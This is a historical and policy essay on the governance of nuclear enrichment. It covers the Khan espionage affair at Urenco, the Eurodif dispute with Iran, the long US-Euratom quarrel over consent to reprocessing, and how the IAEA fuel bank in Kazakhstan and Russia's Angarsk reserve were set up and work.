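Khan's employers handed him much of the technology that people often say he stole. *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, says that they gave him secret documents because of a misunderstanding, although he was cleared only for "restricted" ones. They let him take papers home, where his wife helped to translate them. He carried a writing pad around the production area and asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him.

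FDO moved Khan off centrifuge work in October 1975 because the Dutch authorities were worried about him. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. These contacts were valuable because Pakistan had little industry of its own. Its agents bought 6,200 steel tubes in Europe, as well as inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Khan's plant at Kahuta first enriched uranium in April 1978. Britain did not restrict exports of suitable inverters until that November. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

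The partners' existing rules should have stopped Khan, because anyone from a fourth country needed the Joint Committee's express agreement to see confidential information. According to Hansard (1979), the junior energy minister Norman Lamont told MPs that nobody had sought this agreement for Khan. The Dutch government had not told its partners that he had left for Pakistan, and it reported the apparent breach only long afterwards. In September 1979 the committee concluded that its security rules were adequate in principle but needed better monitoring. This was a fair diagnosis, but it also meant that the safety of each partner's secrets depended on security at the least careful partner's subcontractors.

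A secret Dutch inquiry in 1979 found that Khan could have gathered all of FDO's knowledge of centrifuges, as the broadcaster VPRO reported in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005). The Dutch parliament received an adapted version in 1980. The ministries released the original in December 2005, according to the archive page for the Dutch government's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005).

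The CIA may also have helped Khan stay free. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister at the time, later said the agency had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn more, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983, but his appeal succeeded in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons.

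Khan later sold the technology on. Laufer cites reports that Khan shipped more than 2,000 centrifuge components and sub-assemblies to Iran by 1995. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges. In October 2003 authorities intercepted a ship bound for Libya with components for 1,000 centrifuges.

Khan saw German designs in the Netherlands because the partners had combined their work. Each additional country brought more laboratories and more staff with access, although a purely national programme could also have leaked, as several wartime atomic programmes did. Nuclear safeguards could not have caught Khan, because he took drawings and the uranium accounts at Almelo would still have balanced.

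### The American plant

Urenco later built a plant in the United States without giving its host the technology. The 1992 Washington Agreement (*Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 1994) allowed centrifuge technology into the country only so that a joint venture could "establish, construct and operate" the plant. The agreement treats information contained in the machines as classified, so handing over a component can be as serious as handing over a document. If the United States classifies data that the plant generates, the three European governments and Urenco still have a right to see it.

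According to the Carnegie Endowment, a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), now owns and controls all the classified knowledge that Urenco uses to design and make centrifuges. Urenco was ETC's sole owner until 2006, when the French company Areva took a half share under a treaty that the three governments and France had signed in Cardiff in 2005. Orano now holds that share. Urenco's American subsidiary therefore runs centrifuges that it did not design and does not make.

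Three American power companies joined the project but left after it received its licence, which made Urenco the sole owner. Construction in New Mexico began in 2006. Power Magazine calls the plant the only commercial enrichment facility in the United States.

The agreement also restricts how the United States may use the plant, its technology and the enriched uranium it makes, all of which "shall only be used for peaceful, non-explosive purposes". The same applies to any plutonium that forms when a reactor burns that uranium. This caused a problem for the Tennessee Valley Authority, which bought enrichment from Urenco and also made tritium, a gas that increases the explosive power of American warheads.

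*Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility* (Garvey 2012) set out two readings of the agreement for Congress. On the broad reading, fuel that helps to make tritium for warheads does not have an exclusively peaceful use. On the narrow reading, the agreement covers only the uranium and any further enriched uranium or plutonium produced with it, so tritium is not restricted. The narrow reading explains why the agreement mentions this second-generation material, since a ban on every indirect military use would already have covered it. The broad reading could prohibit a power station from selling electricity to a military base. The US Department of Energy nevertheless took the cautious position that only American uranium enriched with American technology could fuel reactors making tritium.

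Secrecy still depends on the people inside the plant. In 2019 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cited the operator after a classified component left the site. An employee of ETC's American business had deliberately put it in a colleague's lunchbox.

### Eurodif and Iran's billion dollars

France founded Eurodif in 1973 with a simpler design. Its partners helped pay for one large plant in France and received enriched uranium in return. French law alone governed the plant, and the foreign investors did not help run it. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* points out two advantages for non-proliferation. The investors had little opportunity to divert material or technology, and the host already had nuclear weapons, so it had no need to use the plant for a secret programme. However, investors who knew little about the technology could not easily judge whether the company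 was spending their money well.

Italy owned 25% of Eurodif, and Belgium and Spain owned 11% each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. France owned 28% directly. The remaining 25% belonged to Sofidif, a company that was 60% French and 40% Iranian, so Iran indirectly owned 10% of Eurodif.

Iran's shah lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, in return for the right to buy 10% of its output. In 1977 Iran paid $180 million in advance for enrichment. The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Islamic Revolution. The new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first.

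Iran then claimed repayment of its loan with interest, while French companies claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. The companies tried to freeze the loan repayments owed to Iran, which led to the French case *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif*, decided in April 1982. In May 1987 Iran's parliament approved an agreement to send the loan dispute to arbitration. The agreement included a partial repayment of $330 million, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987).

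France and Iran settled at the end of 1991. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion and kept its indirect share. By then it wanted nuclear power again and had asked for uranium under the old contract. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif.

Iran still owned its share of Eurodif, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no right to Eurodif's uranium or access to its technology. France was then also withholding Iran's dividend because of United Nations sanctions.

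Iran cites Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that it needs its own enrichment plants. But Iran had cancelled its orders and stopped paying for them, which is enough to explain why it received no fuel in the early 1980s. The cancellation does not fully explain what happened in 1991, when Iran, still a shareholder, wanted to buy uranium and the French government refused. Even then, Iran accepted a settlement that repaid its loan and gave it no right to uranium. The episode is therefore little evidence that France broke a contract, but it is good evidence that owning part of a plant does not guarantee delivery. Anyone proposing an enrichment consortium with Iran today has to explain what would happen to Iran's deliveries if political relations broke down again.

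### Sharing output or sharing know-how

Eurodif limited the spread of enrichment technology better than Urenco did. Iran's investment in Eurodif gave it no technology to copy, and when it later wanted centrifuges it turned to Khan, whose designs came from Urenco. But Urenco gave its partners more reason to rely on it, because they had a veto, a plant on their own territory and the knowledge to continue enrichment if the others let them down. That knowledge also makes a partner dangerous if its government changes its mind about weapons.

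This comparison rests on one theft and one commercial dispute, and the two consortia had different members. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were allies that already had centrifuge programmes, so they could hardly be denied the technology. It is safer to offer a country without enrichment technology a share of the output than the technology itself, provided the contract covers what happens when relations deteriorate.

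Eurodif's plant used gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, and stopped production in June 2012. World Nuclear News' *EU funding for French enrichment plant expansion* reports that a centrifuge plant replaced it and reached 7.5 million SWU a year in 2016. France did not share its own enrichment technology with its Eurodif partners. It now enriches uranium with centrifuges from ETC.

### Urenco in 2026

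Britain still owns a third of Urenco, and the Netherlands and German power companies own the rest. At the end of 2025 Urenco's four plants, at Almelo, Capenhurst in England, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico, could produce 17.2 million SWU a year. This would fuel about 118 large reactors, on Holdren's estimate of 146,000 SWU per reactor. Urenco's *Full year 2025 audited financial results* (2026) describes plans to add 2.5 million SWU. The company attributes the extra demand to political support for nuclear power in Europe and North America. Its orders were worth €21.3 billion and extended into the 2040s.

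Urenco is also moving towards higher enrichment. Its American plant began enriching uranium to as much as 10% at the end of 2025. It plans to offer enrichment up to 19.75%, just below the threshold for highly enriched uranium, at Capenhurst from 2031. Some new reactor designs need this fuel. By the formula for separative work, enriching uranium to 19.75% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, compared with about 70% for 5%.

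Britain has asked Urenco to support its military enrichment programme, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials reported in *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). The Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint companies to make weapons-grade uranium for weapons, but the clause does not mention submarine fuel. If Urenco asks the Joint Committee what the treaty allows, Germany and the Netherlands will each be able to veto the answer.

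## 1974 to 1996: The dispute with the United States over consent rights

The Euratom Treaty promised companies equal access to uranium, but only to uranium that the Community could get. If a foreign government stopped deliveries, the Supply Agency could divide the remaining supply fairly but do little else. Community ownership did not protect against a supplier's conditions, which still applied after Euratom acquired title to the uranium and could extend to plutonium that later formed in it.

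In 1978 the United States supplied about half of the uranium the Community used for energy. That year Congress passed a law that made further exports conditional on a consent right over reprocessing, meaning nobody could extract plutonium from American-supplied fuel without US approval. The two sides did not settle the dispute until 1996.

### What the early agreements allowed

The United States and Euratom signed a framework agreement in May and June 1958, and Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958) followed that November. An additional agreement took effect in July 1960 and was due to expire at the end of 1995. The United States generally kept the right to inspect plants and records itself in its agreements with individual countries, but with Euratom it relied on the Community's own inspectors.

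Each re-export of American material from the Community needed US approval, but the United States had much less say over what happened to the material while it was there. The old agreement did not require US consent for reprocessing, according to *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996), a review by the US government's audit office, the GAO. A German company could therefore send spent American fuel to France, have the plutonium extracted and take it back without US approval.

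This freedom covered a growing amount of material. In 1958 the US Congress authorised the transfer of 30,000 kg of uranium-235 to Euratom. By the time of a hearing in the 93rd Congress (1973 to 1974), the ceiling had risen to 215,000 kg and members were considering another 368,000 kg.

Many American agreements with other countries included a consent right, but officials rarely used it to refuse requests. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, quotes a finding that they granted requests "almost as a matter of course".

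India's nuclear test in May 1974 made governments more cautious. In 1975 the main supplier countries began meeting in London without their customers. Resources' *Limiting Nuclear Proliferation* describes how they agreed on uniform safeguards for exports and tightened their list of controlled items. President Jimmy Carter went further at home by postponing the American fast breeder reactor, a type designed to produce plutonium, and banning the reprocessing of spent fuel, according to *Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981*.

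### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978

President Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act on 10 March 1978. In section 305, Congress set six criteria for nuclear exports, including IAEA safeguards, physical protection and a ban on explosive use. Two of the others caused the dispute with Euratom because they required buyers to obtain American approval before reprocessing exported material or sending it to another country.

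Section 401 set stricter terms for new co-operation agreements. A partner would also need approval to enrich American uranium or to choose where to store plutonium. A partner without nuclear weapons would have to return what it had received if it exploded a nuclear device or ended IAEA safeguards. Section 404 required the President to start renegotiating existing agreements immediately, of which there were 22 according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)*. He also had to "vigorously seek" to apply the new terms to material the United States had already delivered.

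Congress could not rewrite the Euratom agreement on its own, but it could stop American officials from issuing export licences. Section 304 exempted Euratom from the two disputed criteria for 30 days, and for another 23 months if it agreed to negotiate. After that, the President could extend the exemption one year at a time.

### The deadline of April 1978

The thirty days ran out just after a Community summit in Copenhagen. *Confidence on supply of uranium* (The Press, 1978) reported that eight of the nine members were ready to talk. France objected on principle, because the Act called into question an agreement that still had 17 years to run. The Community depended entirely on the United States for the highly enriched uranium in its research reactors.

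Euratom missed the deadline, so the Act barred the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission from approving exports to Euratom that failed the new criteria, though the President could overrule the Commission. Notes to the US Code, reproduced by CustomsMobile, show that Carter used this power on 27 April to authorise a shipment of nuclear material to India, whose nuclear test had caused much of the alarm.

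Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, told the President in *Letter From Ambassador-at-Large and Special Representative for Non-Proliferation Matters Smith* that he thought Euratom would agree to renegotiate, but that there was resentment in Europe. During his trip to Europe, he toured Eurodif's "huge civil enrichment plant under construction" at Tricastin, which would soon give European companies an alternative to American enrichment.

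In July Euratom agreed to hold discussions, on the condition that they leave out any question before the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study by supplier and customer countries, until that study ended (Carter, 1980, *Exports of Nuclear Fuels*). On 25 August the European Commission (1978) certified that a French company could receive 68,500 kg of natural uranium from the United States under the terms of the 1960 agreement, which still applied. The threatened embargo had therefore lasted about three months at most.

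### The case for a veto and the case against

The United States based its case on how quickly a state can turn separated plutonium into a weapon, possibly within days. Even if inspectors discovered a diversion promptly, other governments could have almost no time to react. Section 303 of the Act therefore required officials, before approving reprocessing at a new plant, to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the state could make an explosive.

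Greenberg cites a House of Representatives report warning that "a sudden political shock" might push a country with plutonium to build weapons. Good inspections beforehand could not rule that out. The only complete answer was to leave the plutonium in the spent fuel, where a state would need longer to use it.

This argument was good for plutonium in general but weaker for the Community's main reprocessing plants, which were in France and Britain, because both countries already had nuclear weapons. It was stronger when the separated plutonium went back to a member without nuclear weapons, such as West Germany.

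The Community's first objection was that the United States had made a binding agreement and could not change the terms halfway through. *Atomic rumblings*, an article on the dispute, reports that members thought Washington was "reneging". European companies had bought reactors and planned their fuel supply around the existing rules. In a government memorandum from early 1980, published by the National Security Archive, some US officials suggested considering an amendment to remove the Act's retroactive provisions. They argued that the United States had to become a more reliable supplier if it wanted to limit the spread of sensitive plants.

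Members also thought that their own inspections were sufficient and that the new rules intruded on sovereign decisions about their nuclear industries. The argument about inspections was weaker, because inspectors could not lengthen the time between diverting nuclear material and building a bomb.

The third objection concerned the Community's internal market. If the United States could approve or refuse each shipment from Germany to France, it could decide which Community companies traded with each other, and this would have undermined the treaty's rule of equal access. The Community therefore insisted that its members counted as one territory, so that only a shipment out of the Community was a re-export.

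Some Europeans also suspected a commercial motive. Resources describes a belief among competitors that the United States' real aim was to keep its dominance in reactor sales. Countries with little energy of their own thought that only a country with large uranium and fossil fuel reserves could put nonproliferation ahead of energy supply. The commercial suspicion is hard to reconcile with the Act's effects, since a supplier that changes its terms after the sale gives customers a reason to go elsewhere.

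### Sixteen waivers and the offer of advance consent

The first two rounds of talks, in November 1978 and September 1979, clarified the two positions but did not reconcile them. In February 1980 Carter issued an order extending the exemption for a year. Presidents Reagan, Bush and Clinton did the same, and the sixteenth and last order ran until 31 December 1995.

To sign each order, the President had to find that ending co-operation with Euratom would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger American security. Four presidents in a row made this finding. The waivers kept trade going, but each gave European companies only a year's certainty, while some of their enrichment contracts ran for decades. The waivers also weakened the American position, because the threat to end co-operation became less believable as every president declined to carry it out.

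Reagan tried to keep the consent right without harming allies. In July 1981 he announced that the United States would not hinder reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where it posed no proliferation risk. In 1982 his officials offered Japan and Euratom "advance consent", under which the United States would approve a whole programme of reprocessing for decades, so that companies no longer had to ask about each batch of fuel.

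*Atomic rumblings* describes Euratom's reaction to an offer of consent for up to 30 years as cool. This is understandable, because its members needed no consent under the 1960 agreement, and accepting even a generous offer meant recognising Washington's right to grant consent.

Other countries took the offer first. Agreements with Sweden and Norway, which took effect in April 1984, let them send American fuel to La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain for the next 30 years, but did not give advance permission for the separated plutonium to return. The 1988 agreement with Japan went much further. It let Japan reprocess fuel at home, including in plants it had not yet built, and bring back plutonium from Europe.

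GAO advised Congress in 1988 that the Japanese agreement did not contain the guarantees of prior approval that the law required. The Senate still voted 53 to 30 against blocking it. An earlier lawsuit against the Scandinavian agreements had also failed, because the court considered the matter a political question. By the time Euratom began serious negotiations, the United States could offer it a model that Congress had let stand.

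### What the two sides agreed

Formal talks opened in March 1992 and took 15 sessions. According to the European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement* (1995), the European side asked the American Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, early in 1994 to exempt the new agreement from the Act's requirements. He refused that June but promised flexibility. The two sides signed the agreement in Brussels on 7 November 1995.

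Article 8 of Euratom's *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996) allows reprocessing in any plant on an agreed list, which at first contained two sites in France and two in Britain. To add a plant, Euratom must notify the United States and confirm that safeguards and physical protection are in place. The United States must acknowledge the notice within 30 days, and its reply may state only that it has received the notice. It can raise concerns in consultations but cannot veto the plant.

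If a quarter of the fuel in a European-built reactor is American, for example, the agreement applies these rules to a quarter of the plutonium the reactor produces. The Commission estimated that the Community held 341 tonnes of plutonium in 1994 and that about 31% of it, or roughly 106 tonnes, was subject to American conditions.

Either side can suspend its consent to reprocessing, but only on "objective evidence" of a serious threat to security or a significant increase in the risk of proliferation. The situation must be as grave as those on a list, such as:

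- a member without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device
- a member leaves the NPT or seriously violates its safeguards agreement
- war or serious disorder directly threatens the protection of the plants

On the American side, only the President can decide to suspend consent, after consultations at cabinet level. He cannot do so simply because he dislikes a member's fuel policy. A suspension would also apply to all the Community's reprocessing of American material, so the President would have to penalise a dozen or more allies even if only one had caused the problem.

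Even then, the Community could keep the old, looser rules for an amount of material equal to what it had held under the earlier agreements. If the United States suspended its consent for a lesser reason, such as a change in American law, Euratom could end the agreement. The Commission had insisted on this protection because Congress could amend the 1978 Act again at any time.

The two sides divided the other disputed points as follows:

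| Question | American position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of American uranium | Prior approval | Free up to 20%; higher enrichment needs written agreement |
| Storage of plutonium and HEU | Approval of each store | Any listed store that meets international protection standards |
| Re-export of LEU | Prior approval | Free to countries on a list supplied by Washington |
| Older material, if the new agreement ends | Indefinite consent rights | Mostly the old rules, with permanent consent to re-export |
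| Separate agreements with Austria, Finland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden | Keep them | Ended, so that one set of rules covers all members |

The Community conceded that reprocessing is subject to American consent, which Washington can withdraw. The United States gave up almost all the practical control that this principle was supposed to provide. It also accepted the Community as a single territory, and GAO expected the annual reports on American material to give totals for the whole Community, not for each country.

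Greenberg considers the agreement the end of a long dismantling of the 1978 Act by successive administrations. The text does not use the word "approval" for reprocessing at the listed plants. GAO found that phrases such as "may be carried out" met the law's requirements, partly because the law prescribed no particular form of consent. GAO's reading of the words is defensible, but Greenberg has the better argument about their purpose. Officials in 1996 could not know whether reprocessing 20 or 30 years later would still leave time for a warning. The right to suspend is meant to deal with that problem, yet GAO itself found it hard to imagine a situation serious enough to trigger it. The Commission told member governments that the consent was in practice irrevocable.

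### The effect on supply

The best-documented interruption of American supplies came at the end of this period, when the old agreement expired on 31 December 1995 before Congress had finished reviewing the new one. GAO reported on 1 March 1996 that the lapse had halted transfers of American nuclear material to Euratom, as well as shipments of such material from Japan to Europe. The Commission had expected a short gap to cause no major damage, but had feared that a gap of many years could cost European companies up to 10 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) in reprocessing and other fuel business.

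The new agreement entered into force later in 1996. Its initial 30-year term ended in 2026, after which it continues for five years at a time unless one side gives six months' notice. The agreement still does not guarantee deliveries. Such agreements authorise co-operation without ensuring that it takes place, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license exports separately (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

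In 1995 the Commission wrote that the European Union no longer depended on the United States for nuclear supplies. This change began before the 1978 Act, since Urenco and Eurodif already existed, but the dispute gave European power companies another reason to buy from them. Another American memorandum from 1980, also published by the National Security Archive, warned that Europe was "rapidly replacing us" as a seller of fuel and reactors to developing countries.

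Europe's own enrichment plants also help to explain the terms of the 1996 agreement. In 1978, the threat of an embargo had led Euratom to agree to talks within months. By 1995, large amounts of US-origin material were still in Europe, but the United States had much less new fuel to withhold.

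## 2003 to 2019: How the nuclear fuel banks were set up and work

The American export law of 1978 also worried many countries outside Euratom, most of which had no enrichment plant of their own. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ended in February 1980, recommended long-term assurances of supply combined with effective safeguards. That June the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states (now 35) that oversees the agency, set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply to work out how to provide them. The committee failed, and it took another three decades to set up the first fuel bank.

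### The committee of the 1980s

About 50 states attended the committee's first five sessions, according to the United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982). One working group drafted principles for nuclear co-operation, while another studied emergency and back-up supplies, starting from an outline by Yugoslavia. The committee tried to decide everything by consensus. In April 1982 it thought the prospects of agreeing on the principles were good.

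The main dispute was over how much inspection a customer should accept in return for a guarantee. According to Fischer, the main suppliers wanted safeguards at least on everything they exported and on any nuclear material made with it. The United States, Canada, Australia and the Scandinavian countries wanted safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities, whether or not these used imports. Importers outside the NPT wanted as few restrictions as possible, and some would have been content with no IAEA safeguards at all.

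The committee worked by consensus, so either side could block agreement indefinitely, and its work ended in 1987 without a result. By 1995 the problem had shrunk. Nuclear fuel was plentiful, and all but three importers had accepted comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear material.

### ElBaradei's proposal and the fear of losing enrichment

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, revived the idea of a multilateral approach to enrichment and reprocessing in the autumn of 2003, the year Iran's secret enrichment plant came to light. He called for an approach that would assure states of fuel while keeping the number of new plants to a minimum. In June 2004 he appointed a group of experts to study the options.

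The experts' report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005), attributed the failures of the 1970s and 1980s mainly to disagreement about which non-proliferation commitments a state had to make before it could take part. The experts thought that the market already provided most of the security that states wanted. For example, one Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies within two years. For countries still worried about supply, enrichment companies could promise to stand in for each other, governments could back those promises, or the IAEA could act as guarantor. More ambitious options included turning national plants into multinational ones.

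The experts thought that to get an IAEA guarantee, a state would probably have to give up its own enrichment and reprocessing and accept the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Two early schemes, an American one from 2005 and one that six supplier countries proposed in 2006, also tied assured fuel to giving up national enrichment.

Many developing countries objected to this. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011) reports that they thought suppliers were trying to form a cartel and make the NPT even more discriminatory. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, told the 2010 NPT review conference that it rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear activities because of their alleged "sensitivity". The suspicion was well founded, since a 2007 British paper argued that fewer enrichment plants meant a lower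 potential for proliferation (quoted in Harvey, *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*).

The objectors also had votes on the Board, where Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, counts 14 members of the movement among the 35 states in early 2011. The schemes that the Board approved therefore require neither the additional protocol nor any promise about enrichment, and a state that already enriches uranium can still apply to the two fuel banks. Harvey thinks the easy terms also suit opponents of proliferation, because they let more states rely on the guarantee.

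ElBaradei suggested three layers of assurance in June 2007. The first was the existing market, the second was promises by supplier governments, and the third was a reserve of LEU for use if the other two failed.

### Paying for the IAEA bank

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, offered the first money for the IAEA's own reserve, $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. The offer was conditional on the IAEA approving the stockpile and member states adding $100 million in cash or the equivalent in LEU. NTI let the agency decide the location and the rules of access.

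The United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. These pledges met the financial condition by 2009, but the Board was still divided. NTI had set a deadline of 2008 and extended it three times, finally to September 2011. The Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010, by a vote rather than by consensus. Including NTI's gift, the pledges totalled about $150 million. Jawerth says in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that this should cover the set-up and running costs until 2036.

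John Ritch, head of the nuclear industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, doubted that the bank solved a real problem. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, he said nobody had explained why governments that refused fuel to a law-abiding country would then supply it through the IAEA. This is a good objection to a bank that must ask suppliers for uranium during a crisis, but it is weaker against one that buys the uranium beforehand, provided the sellers' governments give up any say over where it goes next.

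Rauf (2015), who co-ordinated the IAEA's work on fuel assurances, writes that several supplier states wanted the agency to ask for their consent before passing on uranium they had provided. This was in effect the consent right that the United States had demanded from Euratom. The IAEA's staff refused because it would have let a supplier veto the bank's deliveries, and they insisted on buying uranium without such conditions.

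The bank's model supply agreement leaves some doubt about whether a supplier government could stop a delivery. It makes the LEU subject to any conditions the IAEA needs in order to meet "its obligations" to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. Rauf, citing an internal staff note from 2012, takes this to mean only the IAEA's own rules, but a supplier government could still argue that the clause protects its interests.

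### The site in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, offered to host the bank at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, which had handled nuclear material for more than 60 years. Negotiations with the IAEA took about three and a half years. Rauf thinks this was partly because neither side had done anything like it before. Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the host agreement on 27 August 2015. Kazakhstan leases the storage building to the agency for one euro a year. The agency owns and controls the uranium, and the plant is responsible for its safety and security.

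The site's one obvious drawback is that Kazakhstan has no access to the ocean. The railway to St Petersburg, the nearest seaport according to Rauf, runs for several thousand kilometres, mostly through Russia. The IAEA therefore signed a transit agreement in June 2015 with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, which must let the bank's cargoes cross Russia without interference or tax. The agency later made one with China, which offers a possible route around Russia.

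In 2018 the IAEA signed contracts with the French company Orano and Kazakhstan's state company Kazatomprom to buy low-enriched uranium for the bank. The Astana Times' *IAEA purchases low-enriched uranium for LEU Bank in Kazakhstan* called this the agency's largest purchase since it was founded. The IAEA kept the prices secret to avoid disturbing the market, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA buys uranium for LEU Bank*. Rauf had complained three years earlier that the staff were using confidentiality to deflect questions about how they planned to spend the donors' money.

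Orano's uranium travelled by lorry to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train through Russia to Oskemen, a journey of more than four weeks. The 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019, and the IAEA counts the bank as operational from that day. Kazatomprom delivered the other 28 cylinders on 10 December, which completed the stock of 90 tonnes. Kazatomprom's uranium came from Kazakhstan, but a Russian plant had enriched it, so the IAEA had relied on Russia for both deliveries.

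### How a state would withdraw uranium from the IAEA bank

Suppose a country with one large reactor loses its fuel supplier in a political dispute. Under the IAEA's rules, it can use the agency's fuel bank only if it shows that exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to the power station. It must also have failed to get LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means. A high price alone would presumably not make it eligible.

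The Director General then looks at the country's safeguards record. The country needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium from the bank. The agency must have concluded in its most recent safeguards report that the country diverted no declared nuclear material, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue involving the country.

The Director General decides whether the country qualifies and only has to keep the Board informed. This matters because the Board may include the governments that cut the country off. Those governments could still try to keep a safeguards issue open, but Harvey points out that a majority of the Board can reject a spurious accusation. Even so, a country can lose access while the Board is still looking into the facts, because the rule does not require the Board to find a violation. Governments in serious political disputes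 over their nuclear programmes are the most likely both to face a cut-off and to have a case before the Board.

A qualifying country signs a supply agreement with the IAEA, promising to use the uranium only as fuel for the affected power station and never for weapons or any other military purpose. It needs the IAEA's permission to enrich the uranium further, re-export it or reprocess the spent fuel. It must also follow the agency's standards on safety and protection against theft, and accept liability for accidents once the uranium leaves the bank. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any national export controls. Euratom's members had spent 17 years resisting similar terms from the United States, although under the bank's terms an international agency holds the right of consent.

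The buyer pays whatever the IAEA needs to replace the stock, and does so before delivery. This protects the bank's finances, but the buyer gets no discount and bears the risk that a crisis has pushed up prices. The IAEA then has to buy uranium in the same market where its customer has just been unable to, although other customers may have had no trouble there.

The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders and sends them by train. Ownership passes to the buyer at the plant, so the buyer has to arrange the rest of the journey.

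The uranium leaves the bank as uranium hexafluoride. Before a reactor can use it, a fabrication plant has to convert it to uranium dioxide, press it into pellets and seal them into rods and assemblies that fit that particular reactor. The bank does not provide fabrication. If the supplier that cut a country off was also the only company making assemblies for its reactor, the country could own a full load of enriched uranium and still be unable to refuel.

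### Russia's reserve at Angarsk

Russia offered a reserve in June 2007 and had it ready nine years before the IAEA's bank was ready. The reserve is at Angarsk in Siberia, where Russia and Kazakhstan had just founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre when Russia made the offer. Like Eurodif, this company gives its foreign shareholders access to enrichment but not to the technology. At the end of 2010, Russia held 80% of the shares, and Kazakhstan and Ukraine held 10% each.

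The Board approved the reserve on 27 November 2009, again by a vote, and Russia and the IAEA signed their agreement in March 2010. Russia finished stocking the reserve in late 2010, and the agreement took effect on 29 January 2011. Under the agreement, which Yudin's book reprints, Russia must keep 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride enriched to between 2% and 4.95%, with at least a third at 4.95%. Russia also pays for storage and the IAEA's inspections.

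A withdrawal from Angarsk would go as follows:

1. A member state tells the Director General that it has lost its supply of LEU for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. A customer that has not paid its bills does not qualify.
2. The Director General checks much the same safeguards conditions as for the bank in Kazakhstan. The Board has no vote on the request.
3. The state signs an agreement with the IAEA. It promises to use the uranium only to produce energy and to ask the agency before enriching it further, re-exporting it or reprocessing the spent fuel.
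4. The Director General notifies Russia, which must issue the export licences promptly and deliver the uranium to St Petersburg.
5. Russia receives the average spot price, the current market price for immediate delivery. Ownership passes to the IAEA at the port and almost immediately to the buyer, so that the agency is not liable for an accident on the way.
6. Russia and the IAEA discuss how to refill the reserve.

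The price can change quickly. The IAEA's *Agreement Signed to Set Up a Low Enriched Uranium Reserve* valued the 120 tonnes at roughly $250 million in March 2010, while Yudin's book gives $300 million for early 2011. As with the bank in Kazakhstan, the buyer must find a company that can make the fuel.

Russia has promised in advance to grant the licences, so under the agreement nobody can interfere with the Director General's decision, as Russia's ambassador to the IAEA said in 2009. But the uranium belongs to Russia and sits deep inside its territory until the handover. If Russia breaks its promise, the agreement provides only for consultations. Russia can also end the agreement on a year's notice. The reserve is therefore more useful to a country that has quarrelled with a Western supplier than to one that has quarrelled with Russia.

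### The American stock and the British guarantee

The United States opened a reserve, the American Assured Fuel Supply, in August 2011. It set aside about 230 tonnes of LEU made by diluting surplus highly enriched uranium. The US government owns the stock and decides who may buy from it, and exports need US licences. The reserve could help a country that has lost a Russian or European supplier, but it does not protect buyers against a change in US policy.

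Britain proposed the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, which relies on a government promise instead of a stockpile and belongs to ElBaradei's second layer. The Board approved it in March 2011. The supplier's government, the customer's government and the IAEA sign an agreement alongside an ordinary enrichment contract. The supplier's government promises not to interrupt deliveries and attaches the export licence to the agreement. The customer must be a party to the NPT and meet the same safeguards conditions as for the fuel banks. Britain originally wanted to require the additional protocol as well, but the approved version left it out.

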